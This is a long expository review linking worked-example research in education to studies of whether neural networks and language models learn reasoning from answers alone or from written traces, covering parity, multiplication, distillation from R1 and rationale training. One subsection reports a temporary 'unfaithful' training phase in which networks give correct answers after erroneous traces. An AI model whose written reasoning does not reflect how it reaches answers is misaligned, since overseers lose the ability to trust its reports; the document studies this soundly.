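The same student can also be more advanced at some tasks than at others. Kalyuga describes a simulation of gases in which Lee and colleagues added pictures, such as burners to represent temperature. When students had to consider two quantities at a time, the pictures helped those who knew little science and hindered those who knew more. When they had to consider three, the pictures helped both groups.

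### When explanations stop helping

Redundancy might also explain why adding the "why" and "how" to solved circuits did not help vocational students in 2006. The explanations could have helped with the first few circuits but become a burden by the sixth, leaving no overall gain.

Van Gog, Paas and van Merriënboer (2008) tested this in *Effects of studying sequences of process-oriented and product-oriented worked examples*. Students studied four solved circuits and took a test, then studied four more and took another. In both rounds, one group got process-oriented examples, which include the reasons for the steps, and another got product-oriented examples, which show only the steps. The other two groups switched types after the first test, one in each direction.

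The outcome was efficiency, which combines a student's test score with the mental effort the student reported during the test. The usual formula is

E = (z_P − z_M) / √2

where z_P is the score and z_M the effort, each measured in standard deviations from the average. A student with an average score and effort one standard deviation below average gets about 0.71. So does a student with average effort and a score one standard deviation above average.

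Students who had seen the reasons were more efficient on the first test, but on the second, those who kept getting reasons were less efficient than those who continued with steps alone. Van Gog concluded that training should begin with explained examples, then move to unexplained ones, examples with more and more blanks, and finally ordinary problems.

The experiment supports only part of this advice. The students who got reasons first and steps alone afterwards were not significantly more efficient on the second test than the two groups that had started with steps alone. The results therefore support stopping explanations in time more than they support starting with them. Because efficiency includes effort, it can also fall without a drop in test scores.

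### Productive failure

The main challenge to this body of work is productive failure, the idea that students should attempt a problem before anyone teaches them how to solve it. Most will fail, but they may discover what they don't know and learn more from the instruction that follows. If this is right, some of the searching that cognitive load theory treats as waste is useful, even for beginners.

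Some early experiments on the order of problems and examples support this. Renkl and colleagues describe a study by Gräsel and Mandl in which people learning medical diagnosis learned more from a model solution after trying a problem themselves. They also report that Stark and others taught interest calculations either with examples alone or with problems followed by examples. Students who began with a problem processed the examples more actively and learned more. But the comparison group solved no problems, so the benefit could have come from practice rather than attempting the problem first.

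Later experiments gave both groups the same number of problems and examples and changed only the order. Van Harsel, Hoogerheide and colleagues describe one from 2011 in *Effects of different sequences of examples and problems on motivation and learning*. Students who began with an example did better than students who began with a problem, who did no better than students who never saw an example. The 2011 researchers suspected that an early failure had discouraged students. Van Harsel and colleagues then tested the two orders with 124 engineering students, who had to estimate the area under a curve, and again with 81 trainee teachers. The order did not affect test scores or students' confidence in either experiment.

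These results count against the simple claim that it is better to try a problem before seeing the solution. They count less against productive failure as teachers usually practise it, where students have time to invent their own methods and the teacher then compares these with the standard method. The students in these experiments instead got a problem and then a ready-made solution.

Cognitive load researchers can reply that trying first suits students who already know enough to make a sensible attempt. This is supported by an experiment with engineering students, *Encountering the expertise reversal effect with a computer-based environment*, in which Reisslein, Atkinson and colleagues found no overall difference between starting with examples, starting with problems, and fading. But students with little prior knowledge did better by 0.33 standard deviations when they started with examples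 rather than problems, while those with more knowledge did worse by 0.37, according to Kalyuga's review.

The reply is only convincing if researchers measure learners' knowledge in advance. In *The variability effect in high and low guidance instruction*, Likourezos and Kalyuga (2019) taught quadratic functions to 68 adults preparing for university, whom they classed as novices because the topic was new to them. After a demonstration on the board, some studied worked examples and others solved problems without guidance. Those who studied examples did not do significantly better. Likourezos and Kalyuga acknowledged that the sample was small, but they also noted that the students had averaged 70% on earlier class tests, so expertise reversal might have weakened the effect. This may be true, but the theory is hard to test if researchers can reclassify novices after a null result.

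### A prediction about shown reasoning

If the value of help depends on prior knowledge, the value of the reasoning in a solution should too. "Multiply, because the two errors are independent" can correct a student who was about to add, but a student who would have multiplied anyway gains nothing from the sentence and has to spend time reading it. Process data should therefore help a model most where the model can't yet work out for itself why the expert took a step, and the same explanations should help a more capable model less.

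The prediction that redundant help harms advanced learners applies less easily to language models, because it depends on the limits of human working memory. Suppose a model already gives each token of an explanation a probability of 0.99. Each term in the training formula is then about −0.01, so training the model to imitate the explanation will hardly change it. For such a model, redundant reasoning would mostly waste training data.

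## Can a network trained only on answers find the steps itself?

When a large language model solves a problem, it is hard to tell whether it worked out the method or learned it from its training text. To avoid this ambiguity, researchers train small networks from scratch on a single task. Because they write every training example, they can train one network on answers alone and an otherwise identical network on both the answers and the steps.

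### Parity

The parity of a string of bits is odd if the string contains an odd number of ones, and even otherwise. Changing any single bit changes the parity, so someone who sees all but one bit can only guess it.

Most theorists study a harder version, in which only some positions count and the learner has to discover which. Suppose positions 1, 3, 4 and 6 count. The string 10010100 has ones in three of them (1, 4 and 6), so the answer is odd. Answer-only data would pair the string with "odd". Data with steps would also give the parity of positions 1 and 3 (odd) and of positions 4 and 6 (even). Each step then combines only two items, and a learner can find the right two by checking pairs.

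Networks learn by gradient descent, which moves each parameter slightly in the direction that would reduce the error on the training examples. This works well when a partly correct method gives partly correct answers. But with parity, a network that has found three of the four positions does no better than one that has found none.

A short calculation shows how little there is to follow. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity h(x) of a string x is the product of the bits that count. Let f(x) be the network's output, let g(x) be the rate at which that output changes as one parameter increases, and let E stand for the average over all strings. The gradient of the squared error for that parameter is

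2E[f(x)g(x)] − 2E[h(x)g(x)]

Only the second term depends on which positions count. But any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated, and g can't correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions at once:

Σ E[h(x)g(x)]² ≤ E[g(x)²], summing over every candidate parity h

If 32 of 64 positions count, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ candidates. The part of the gradient that points to the right candidate is typically more than a billion times smaller than g, and ordinary rounding error can mask it.

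Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved a limit of this kind. Suppose the number of positions that count grows in proportion to the string's length d, and every gradient contains a tiny worst-case error. Then any method that uses only polynomially many gradients almost always produces a network barely better than one that outputs zero for every string. With exponentially many examples, that network's squared error is at least 1 − e^(−Ω(d)), where Ω(d) grows at least in proportion to d, while always outputting zero has an error of 1. They proved a weaker version for more realistic amounts of data.

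They also proved that a single gradient update is enough when training supplies the true intermediate parities and somewhat more than d² examples. For instance, suppose one step combines positions 4 and 6. In ±1 notation, the product of those two bits and the step's result is always 1, so over 10,000 examples it adds up to 10,000. For a wrong pair, the product is sometimes 1 and sometimes −1, and the total is typically around 100, which makes the right pair easy to identify.

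Kim and Suzuki's positive result is limited because they built the rule for combining two bits into their transformer (the type of network behind most language models), so it only had to learn which positions to combine. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, had proved a broader result for a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time. Any function computable in polynomial time can be broken down into logic gates with a few inputs each, and their network can learn the function efficiently if training shows it the output of every gate. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions can't be learned efficiently from answers alone.

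An expert's published solution leaves out most of the "gates", and the theorem gives no guarantee for a solution with gaps. Wies and colleagues left open how much a solution can omit.

Experiments on ordinary transformers agree with the theory. Wies and colleagues trained a network the size of BERT, a 2018 language model, to compute the parity of half the bits in a string. With 32-bit strings and answers alone, it had learned nothing after more than 2 million training steps, but it learned the task easily when the training data included the intermediate parities. Kim and Suzuki found a similar contrast with 64-bit strings. In their experiments, the intermediate steps didn't help if the network had to build each one on its own earlier outputs, because early mistakes corrupted every later step. The network succeeded when training gave it the correct earlier steps, as imitation training does,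 or when a filter kept it from building on steps it had not yet learned.

### How general is the barrier?

The proof requires many possible parities. If every position counts, there is only one, so the proof no longer applies. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) proved in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that the outcome then depends on the network's starting weights. A two-layer network that starts with random weights of +1 and −1 can learn the parity of the whole string perfectly in a polynomial number of training steps. If the starting weights are drawn from a bell curve, which is closer to common practice, the same network does no better than guessing after polynomially many steps.

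The difference probably arises because weights of ±1 make each neuron's weighted sum a kind of count, which determines the parity. Large random changes to the weights distort the count, though small ones do no harm. The network that succeeds therefore started from weights that happened to suit the task. Wies and colleagues note a similar exception for hidden subsets, which a network can learn from answers if it trains on small random batches and starts from elaborate, specially designed weights.

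Parity is also an extreme case, since most tasks reward partial progress. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) proposes a broader measure called the globality degree, roughly the smallest number of pieces of the input that together give any information about the answer. Transformers trained from scratch struggle when this number is high. Giving them space to write in, without examples of what to write, doesn't solve the problem. Training them on every step does, but the resulting model can still be brittle.

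### The answers contain the information

Answer-only data can contain enough information even when gradient descent fails to learn from it. In the hidden-parity problem, each labelled string gives one equation about which positions count, and for 64-bit strings, a little over 64 random equations are normally enough to identify those positions. Gaussian elimination, a standard algebraic method, solves them quickly. Gradient descent can't do the same because it averages over examples instead of combining them like equations.

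Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, studied how many examples a learner needs in general. They treat an expert as a fixed rule that produces T tokens, one at a time, the last of which is the answer. They assume the rule belongs to a class for which a single step can be learned. If the training data includes all T tokens, the number of examples needed does not depend on T. If the data includes only the answer, the number grows at most in proportion to T, and much more slowly for some classes of rule.

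So learning a 1,000-step rule from answers might take something like 1,000 times as many examples as learning a one-step rule. That is expensive but far from impossible. The catch is that these results count examples and ignore computing time. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) makes the catch easy to see. Let M be the number of steps and ε the error rate that one will accept. The theorem is

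examples needed with answers only ≤ (40M/ε) × (1 + examples needed with traces, at error ε/24)

Because the traces are missing, the proof runs a trace-based learner on every possible set of traces for the training problems, then uses fresh answers to pick a good result. With 100 problems and ten yes-or-no steps in each, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets to try.

Worked examples save students from searching for a solution, whereas traces save the training process from searching for the method itself, which gradient descent can't do on these tasks.

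The traces also help more when they all take the steps in the same order. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), transformers learned parities of 100-bit strings from traces that worked through the relevant bits one at a time. When every trace used the same order, the number of examples needed hardly depended on how many bits were relevant. When each trace used its own random order, it grew almost in proportion to the number of relevant bits, although learning was still easier than without traces. Real collections of expert work mix the habits of many people, so each example may teach less than one from a single consistent author.

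### Multiplying four-digit numbers

Multiplication allows more partial success than parity because some digits of the answer are easy to predict. Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, with the digits reversed so that the units came first. After training on answers alone, it got about 81% of individual digits right but fewer than 1% of whole answers. Neither longer training nor a 12-layer network helped.

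They then trained an identical network on examples that included the partial products and running sums. After each pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the written steps, until only the problem and the answer remained. The procedure resembles fading, except that the network ends up writing no steps. The network answered every test problem correctly.

By the end, both networks were training on the same kind of example, a problem followed by its answer. The second network's success shows that two layers are enough to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the steps. The first network was also large enough to do this, but its training never produced the solution.

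The digit-by-digit results show where training stalled. If the two numbers are a₃a₂a₁a₀ and b₃b₂b₁b₀ and the answer is c₇…c₀, each digit cₖ is the last digit of a running total ĉₖ, which is the sum of the carry and all the products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k. Including products that contribute through the carry, c₀ depends on one product, c₁ on three, c₃ on ten and c₆ on sixteen. The answer-only network quickly learned c₀, c₁ and the leading digit c₇, which can usually be estimated from the first digits of the two numbers. It learned c₂ later and never mastered c₃ to c₆. When Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time, they found that some digits that should have affected the middle of the answer had little influence on it.

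The successful network learned to compute and store partial products as intermediate steps, even though it writes only the answer. While it reads the digit b₂, for example, one attention head (a component that gathers information from other positions) draws on a₁ and b₁, and another draws on a₀ and b₂. The network stores the results at that position. When it later has to write c₂, heads in the second layer retrieve the products they need from this position and others like it.

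Bai and colleagues concluded that ordinary training had settled on a solution that lacked these long-range connections. To test this, they added a second training objective that rewarded the answer-only network for representing the running total ĉₖ internally as it wrote each digit:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of (predicted ĉₖ − true ĉₖ)²

where λ sets the weight of the new objective. This network learned to get 99% of products right without ever seeing a written step. But it did not learn from answers alone, because training still gave it the correct running totals, as target numbers instead of text. The experiment shows that the steps don't have to appear as writing. It doesn't show that the network could have discovered them.

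### Is distance the real problem?

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication doesn't inherently require long-range connections. Schoolchildren multiply long numbers by working with a few neighbouring digits at a time. On this view, the need for long-range connections comes from writing the digits in a row and processing them with a transformer that has a fixed number of layers.

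Wei demonstrated this with binary numbers on a two-dimensional grid. The cell in row i and column j starts with the product aᵢbⱼ. Values then slide diagonally into the first column, where they add up and carry. To multiply 5 (101) by 7 (111), the column sums are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, and carrying turns these into 100011, which is 35. Every move involves only neighbouring cells. A network with only 321 parameters learned the rule from numbers of two to six bits. By applying it repeatedly, the network got every tested product right, up to numbers of 4,096 bits.

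This is strong evidence that multiplication doesn't have to involve distance. It is weaker evidence against Bai and colleagues' conclusion, which was about transformers trained to predict the next token. It also doesn't support the idea that training on answers alone is enough, because the network was given more of the process than in most experiments. The grid contains all the partial products before the network does anything, and Wei trained the network on single correct steps, starting from random points in the calculation.

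Wei trained five other networks, including three transformers, on the same grids. All five learned to predict the next step perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had to repeat that step to multiply longer numbers.

Wei mentions a better counterexample in passing. Qiu and colleagues (2024) raised a transformer's accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9% by reversing the order of the answer's digits, adding layers, balancing the examples, and starting with shorter problems. If that result holds, the claim that transformers can't learn multiplication from answers is too strong. However, starting with short problems may indirectly supply the steps, since a number times a single digit is one of the partial products of a longer multiplication. Bai and colleagues also cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95%. They take this to suggest that size doesn't solve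 the problem, but 95% is far higher than 1%, even if the model differed from theirs in more than size.

### Familiar facts in new combinations

Bai and colleagues tested their networks on new problems of the same length as those in training. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, in which networks had to apply a familiar kind of reasoning to facts they knew but had never combined. The researchers invented 1,000 entities with random attributes and relations, and trained 12-layer transformers on every individual fact about them, such as Alice's height or employer. The training data also included questions that combine several facts, but these covered only 900 of the entities. The test questions covered the other 100.

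For each of four kinds of question, one network trained on only answers and another on traces followed by answers. Comparison questions require finding the tallest of several people, and sorting questions require putting them all in order of height. Composition questions require following a chain, such as finding the city where Alice's employer has its headquarters. The trace for that question names Alice's employer before the city. Intersection questions require finding the one person who meets several conditions.

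Both networks scored 100% on familiar entities in every task. With new ones, the results were very different:

| Task | Answers only | Traces and answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison, 3 entities | 91% | 96% |
| Sorting, 3 entities | 18% | 92% |
| Composition, 2 steps | 0% | 100% |
| Intersection, 2 conditions | 0% | 1% |

A test on familiar entities alone would have shown no benefit from the traces. The 0% on composition is a very clear case of brittle success, because the network had learned both facts and had answered questions of exactly this form.

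The likely reason is that the second lookup depends on the first. A network that writes the employer's name can then look up the headquarters as it would for a single-fact question. A network that writes only the answer has to do the second lookup in its later layers, using a name that isn't in the text, and it practiced this in training only with familiar entities. Comparison questions don't have this dependency, since a network can look up three heights in parallel, and training on answers alone worked almost as well for them.

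The sorting scores include partial credit, apparently for each entity in the right place. If so, random orderings of the three names would average 33%, and a network that scored 18% was probably often naming people who weren't on the list. With four entities, the scores were 4% without traces and 83% with them.

Traces can fail too, as they did on the intersection task. In one version, the trace listed everyone who met each condition. The network produced these lists perfectly for the new questions but then gave the right answer only 1% of the time. Pengmei and colleagues also added a count of who appeared on all the lists, before or after the lists, but accuracy never rose above 7%.

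This fits the theorem about logic gates, which requires each step to depend on only a few earlier results. With 1,000 entities and about 50 possible values, each list would have around 20 names, and the last step has to find the one name that appears in every list. A trace that checked the names one by one might have worked. Finished solutions often make a similar jump, giving all the evidence but leaving the reader to see what follows from it.

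Architecture also matters. Mamba, a different type of network, learned to compare familiar entities perfectly but scored close to zero on new ones, even with the same traces.

### When answers run ahead of traces

Pengmei and colleagues also followed the trace-trained networks through training and described a temporary unfaithful phase. At each point they measured the share of questions on which a network gave a correct answer after a trace containing an error. In comparison and sorting, this share was close to zero at first, rose in the middle of training, and fell back towards the end. The rise was larger and lasted longer on harder tasks.

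They interpret the gap as a sign that the networks find a shortcut to the answer before they learn to follow their own steps. The measurements support this less well than it may seem. Accuracy on the traces alone rose faster than accuracy on the answers, so the networks were not generally learning to answer before they learned to write the steps. Either of two other effects could also produce a gap without any shortcut. In a comparison of three people, a network that picks one at random will be right a third of the time, whatever its trace contains. In sorting, an answer with one name in the right place earns partial credit, but gets none under the stricter measure.

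Even so, the networks gave some right answers after wrong traces, though less often as training went on. Stopping training early because the answers looked good enough would have produced a model with less reliable traces.

### Reasoning silently

The multiplication network with its stored products proves that transformers can carry out several steps without writing them out. Pan and colleagues review experiments on how this ability develops when nobody supplies the steps. In these experiments, transformers first memorise combined facts and much later, often suddenly, begin to combine facts they have not seen together. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

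The jump comes sooner when training contains many combined facts for each individual one. Ordinary text often has too few, but experimenters have produced the jump by adding artificial examples. The data required also grows exponentially with the number of steps, unless training begins with shorter chains. When silent reasoning emerges, it may not extend to facts that training never combined with others. The weak point is still the second lookup, as it was for Pengmei and colleagues.

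Large language models have a similar weakness with newly learned facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so that no shortcut from earlier training could help. The models could combine two of these facts if they wrote out the steps, but not if they had to answer immediately. They sometimes succeeded without writing out the steps when one fact was invented and they had learned the other in earlier training. Perhaps well-known facts are available in more of a model's layers because they appeared in many contexts during training, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

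Silent reasoning about well-known facts has improved. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026) tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall 86 and then radon, and must answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, better than the newer Opus 4.5. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4, the three-step score is close to the square of the two-step score. If that pattern continued, accuracy would fall quickly in longer chains.

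In June 2026, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what models can do without writing out any reasoning by how long people need for the same tasks. This time has been doubling about once a year. An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write out their reasoning, found a doubling time of 182 days. Redwood Research attributes most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning. But the two studies used different kinds of task, and some of Redwood's questions test recall more than reasoning, so the comparison between the two doubling times is only approximate.

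These models have also read a huge number of written solutions. Their ability to answer without writing out steps shows that a transformer can work through a few steps internally, but it is poor evidence that a model could have learned those steps from answers alone.

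## What happens when a language model imitates only finished responses?

Unlike a network trained from scratch, which has no reasoning to lose, a large language model can often already write good solutions. Further imitation training can therefore improve that ability, leave it unchanged, or replace it with something worse.

### Copying ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's replies and reported that these models performed nearly as well as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

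But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, LLaMA 13B's score fell from 20 to 15 after training to imitate ChatGPT, which scored 31. The model had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time and the trained one 81%. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the trained model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was wrong.

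This is a good example of confident, unsupported conclusions, but it is only weak evidence of missing reasoning, because Natural Questions mostly tests recall. The scoring also requires an exact match, which penalises chatty replies. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained the 13B model on about 6,000 short factual answers from ChatGPT, it scored 27. That is too few examples to teach it much of Wikipedia, so they more likely taught it how to give answers it already knew.

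Other researchers tried imitating richer text. Orca, a model that Mukherjee and colleagues introduced in June 2023, learned from explanations written by GPT-4. Reasoning models, which write a long trace before they respond, later provided much more of this kind of text. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) describes training on these traces as now the standard recipe for small models. It cites a comparison by the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which a model trained on traces from DeepSeek's R1 averaged 71.55 across several benchmarks, while a similar model trained only by reinforcement learning averaged 58.45.

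### Visible responses and full traces

Many companies hide their models' reasoning traces and show only the response. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, measured what a student model misses without the traces. They used R1, whose traces are public, as the teacher, and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as the students. They trained one copy of each student on R1's visible responses to 10,000 problems in mathematics, science, programming and logic. They trained another copy on R1's full traces, which averaged about 6,100 tokens, followed by the responses.

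| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Responses only | Traces and responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 71.2 | 61.0 | 72.2 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 59.6 |
| Qwen, JEEBench (physics, chemistry, mathematics) | 28.3 | 21.6 | 43.7 |
| Llama, JEEBench | 16.6 | 17.2 | 23.8 |
| Qwen, LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.9 | 25.4 | 33.2 |
| Llama, LiveCodeBench | 13.1 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

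Qwen got worse at MATH500 by imitating the solutions of R1, a much stronger model that scores 91.6% on the test. With 500 problems, each score has a chance error of about two points, so the ten-point loss is probably real, but the one-point gain from traces could be noise. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already optimised it for this test, in which case further training could lower its score much more than raise it. The evidence that traces help is clearer on JEEBench, where they raised Qwen's score by 15 points while responses lowered it by 7.

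Training on finished responses hardly changed Llama's scores in mathematics and science, while training on reasoning traces raised them. Both kinds of training lowered its programming scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning in a mathematical style suits programming badly, and that the test may expect a different output format.

The "answer-only" responses printed in the paper contain derivations, which makes them finished-solution data. One problem is to expand (x + y + z)²⁰²⁶ + (x − y − z)²⁰²⁶ and count the terms that don't cancel. In its response, R1 writes out the general term of each expansion, adds up the number of surviving terms, and arrives at 1014² = 1,028,196. In its trace for the same problem, R1 also considers the tempting but mistaken idea that y and z must both have even exponents. It tries the exponent 2 in place of 2026, finds that the term yz survives, and concludes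 that only the sum of the two exponents has to be even.

Qwen became less accurate after training on worked solutions, which is more surprising than if it had trained on bare answers. Adding a short summary of each reasoning trace to the responses raised all six scores, but by no more than 2.4 points. The summaries apparently provide little of the benefit of the full traces.

Training on full reasoning traces doesn't always improve a model either. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen on traces from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Qwen's scores fell to 63.2% on MATH500 and 19.7% on JEEBench. The teacher scores 81.4% and 32.6% on the same tests, so Qwen got worse by copying the reasoning of a model that outperformed it.

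Training on reasoning traces also helps with some tasks outside mathematics. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes student models that learned to do tasks on websites by imitating a stronger model. They succeeded on 41.5% of tasks when the training examples included the stronger model's reasoning and on 33.6% when the researchers removed it.

### How much of the loss is format?

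Training on responses also changes how a student model formats its answers and how much it writes before answering. Either change could lower its scores without making it less capable.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test this separately, but another of their results suggests that format matters. Training Qwen on responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini lowered its programming score from 28.9% to 0.8%, while its MATH500 score only fell to 68.4%. Since its math score held up much better, Qwen could probably still program but had stopped presenting its programs in the form that the test requires.

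In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) took four models that normally write reasoning traces and trained them on chemistry questions whose answers included an explanation but no separate trace. Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, stopped writing traces for chemistry questions altogether. Their accuracy on those questions still improved, to between 50% and 57%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the change.

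Qwen3-8B also began to skip traces on school mathematics problems, which were not part of the training. In one version of the experiment, it wrote a complete trace for only 60% of them. It got 80% of all the problems right, but 98% of those with a complete trace. Its accuracy on the rest must therefore have been about

(0.80 − 0.60 × 0.98) / 0.40 ≈ 53%

Although the problems without a trace may have been harder, a difference this large suggests that the model could still reason but did so less often.

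If so, a small change to the training formula might prevent the problem. Twist and colleagues put an empty trace before each answer but left it out of the quantity that training maximises, so training did not reward the model for leaving the trace empty. With this change, three of the four models kept far more of their traces. The fourth, Olmo-3-7B, tended to produce incomplete traces regardless of the method.

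Qwen2.5, the student in the R1 comparison, doesn't write separate traces, but it too may have learned to reason less before giving an answer. If so, some of its ten-point loss would come from skipping reasoning it could still do. Having the trained student reason at length before answering would help settle this.

### Where written reasoning doesn't help

The case for traces is much weaker outside mathematics and science. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on 18 tasks, either with answers alone or with a rationale, a short piece of reasoning, before each answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right answer. Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four mathematics tasks but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks, including several that involve classifying short texts.

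The content of the rationales caused the harm. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with meaningless tokens of the same length, accuracy returned to the level of answer-only training. They also examined 100 questions that the model got right after answer-only training but wrong after training with rationales. Its reasoning was illogical in 57 of them. In others it was sensible but useless. For example, when asked to classify the question "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?", the model reasoned that the question was about a position and chose "entity", but the dataset's label is "human beings". A model can learn that convention from labelled examples but not by reasoning.

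Harder tasks benefited more. Zhu and colleagues fitted a line to their results:

change in accuracy = 0.0029 × L − 0.5567

where L is the average length of the reasoning that Llama 2 writes for the task before any of this training. By this estimate, rationales start to help when L is above about 190. The formula is rough, but it agrees with the small-network experiments, in which written steps helped most when each step depended on an earlier one. A model can often judge the topic of a news story without any such chain.

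The student's size also matters. Boizard and colleagues had one teacher, Qwen3-235B, respond to the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, and trained students of five sizes on each set of outputs. The table shows how many points students gained or lost when trained on reasoning traces and answers instead of ordinary responses.

| Training data and test | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
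| General data, open-ended mathematics | +4.7 | +19.6 | +15.5 | +21.3 | +21.1 |
| General data, general multiple choice | −6.1 | −0.2 | +3.6 | +5.2 | +8.1 |
| Mathematics data, general open-ended questions | −23.6 | −12.5 | −11.2 | −6.1 | −1.6 |

Training on traces won 28 of the study's 40 comparisons, and most of its losses were with the smaller student models. Small models often wrote long traces that restated the problem or reached dead ends. At every model size, wrong answers came with longer traces than right ones.

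These comparisons also don't account for computing power. A trace is 5 to 20 times as long as an ordinary response, so a developer could use the same computing power to train a larger model on ordinary responses. Boizard and colleagues found that this was usually the better choice. They also found that training on ordinary responses first and using traces for only the last quarter of the examples gave most of the benefit with less computing power.

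The smallest models lose the most from traces, which seems to contradict the expertise-reversal prediction that explanations should help weaker learners more. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to reconcile the two in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*. They trained models on Chinese-language tasks such as identifying a writer's stance. Models trained to write a rationale before the label did worse than models trained to write only the label, by 12 points at 0.5 billion parameters and about 4 points at 32 billion.

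Part of the problem lies in the arithmetic of training. If a rationale has 99 tokens and the label has one, the label accounts for only 1% of the terms in the training formula. Shi and colleagues therefore had the model learn labels and rationales as separate outputs, and gave the two equal weight:

loss = average loss per label token + average loss per rationale token

When asked for the label immediately, this model beat the one trained only on labels at every size, by 3.6 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.4 at 32 billion. So the explanations did help the weakest model most, as long as it didn't have to write its own before answering.

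### Imitating someone who knows more

None of this explains why good solutions would make a student worse at mathematics. One possible reason is that the expert who wrote them knew something the student doesn't.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The imitator sees which box the expert opens and what is inside, but never learns what the expert knew. If a is the box opened and o is what it contains, the imitator correctly concludes that

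P(a = 1) = P(a = 2) = 1/2 and P(o = prize | a) = 1

In other words, the expert opens each box half the time and always wins. Now the imitator has to play. It picks a box at random, as the first formula suggests, and the second formula then makes it certain of winning. Its real chance is

P(o = prize | do(a)) = Σ P(o = prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2, summing over both positions θ of the prize

The notation do(a) means the player chose the box without knowing where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues call the imitator's mistake a self-delusion, because the imitator treats its own guess as evidence about the world.

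The same thing can happen with text. A model might learn to write medical reports from patients' notes, although the doctors who wrote the original reports had also seen X-rays. If half the reports mention a fracture on the left and half on the right, the model will learn to name a side at random and write the rest of the report as if it had seen the fracture there. Gudibande and colleagues similarly argue that training a model to imitate one with more factual knowledge teaches it to guess facts, though they did not test this.

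Mathematics is different in that the problem itself determines the answer. Ortega and colleagues point out that the delusion matters less when the imitator's observations reveal what the expert knew. But a student that can't solve the problem without writing out its reasoning is in much the same position as one that lacks the information. R1 usually generates thousands of tokens to find an approach that works before it starts its visible response. A student that imitates only the response learns to commit to an approach immediately and continue as if it were known to work. Training on full traces would help because they also show the search.

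This account fits Qwen's results, but Zhang and colleagues did not set out to test it. A direct test would compare two sets of equally accurate responses to the same problems, one written after a hidden trace and one without. The web-agent experiments are fairly close to such a test. Students scored 24.4% instead of 41.5% when their teacher had a larger thinking budget. The teacher's visible reasoning was no longer than before, and the researchers suspect that more of its reasoning was hidden.

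There is better evidence that training on answers alone makes models overconfident. Zhu and colleagues asked each model every question ten times and took the share of samples that gave the most common answer as its confidence. They then sorted the questions into bins by confidence and calculated the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (share of questions in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

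On the four mathematics tasks and one science task where rationales improved this measure most, the error averaged 0.12 for the original model, 0.51 after training on answers alone, and 0.06 after training with rationales. The answer-only model was also much less accurate, so it was probably repeating the same wrong answers because it had learned to be as definite as the answer key without learning how to get the answers.

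Training on finished work by human experts can also make a model perform worse. Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (2026), in *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, trained Qwen3 models to summarise Canadian court opinions and measured the share of each opinion's main arguments that the summaries included. Training on 1,000 summaries by legal experts raised this share from 0.41 to 0.60 for the smallest model but lowered it from 0.66 to 0.53 for the largest, which had 8 billion parameters. Training the 8B model on a larger Qwen3 model's summaries of the same opinions instead raised its share to 0.78, and adding the larger model's reasoning traces made almost no difference.

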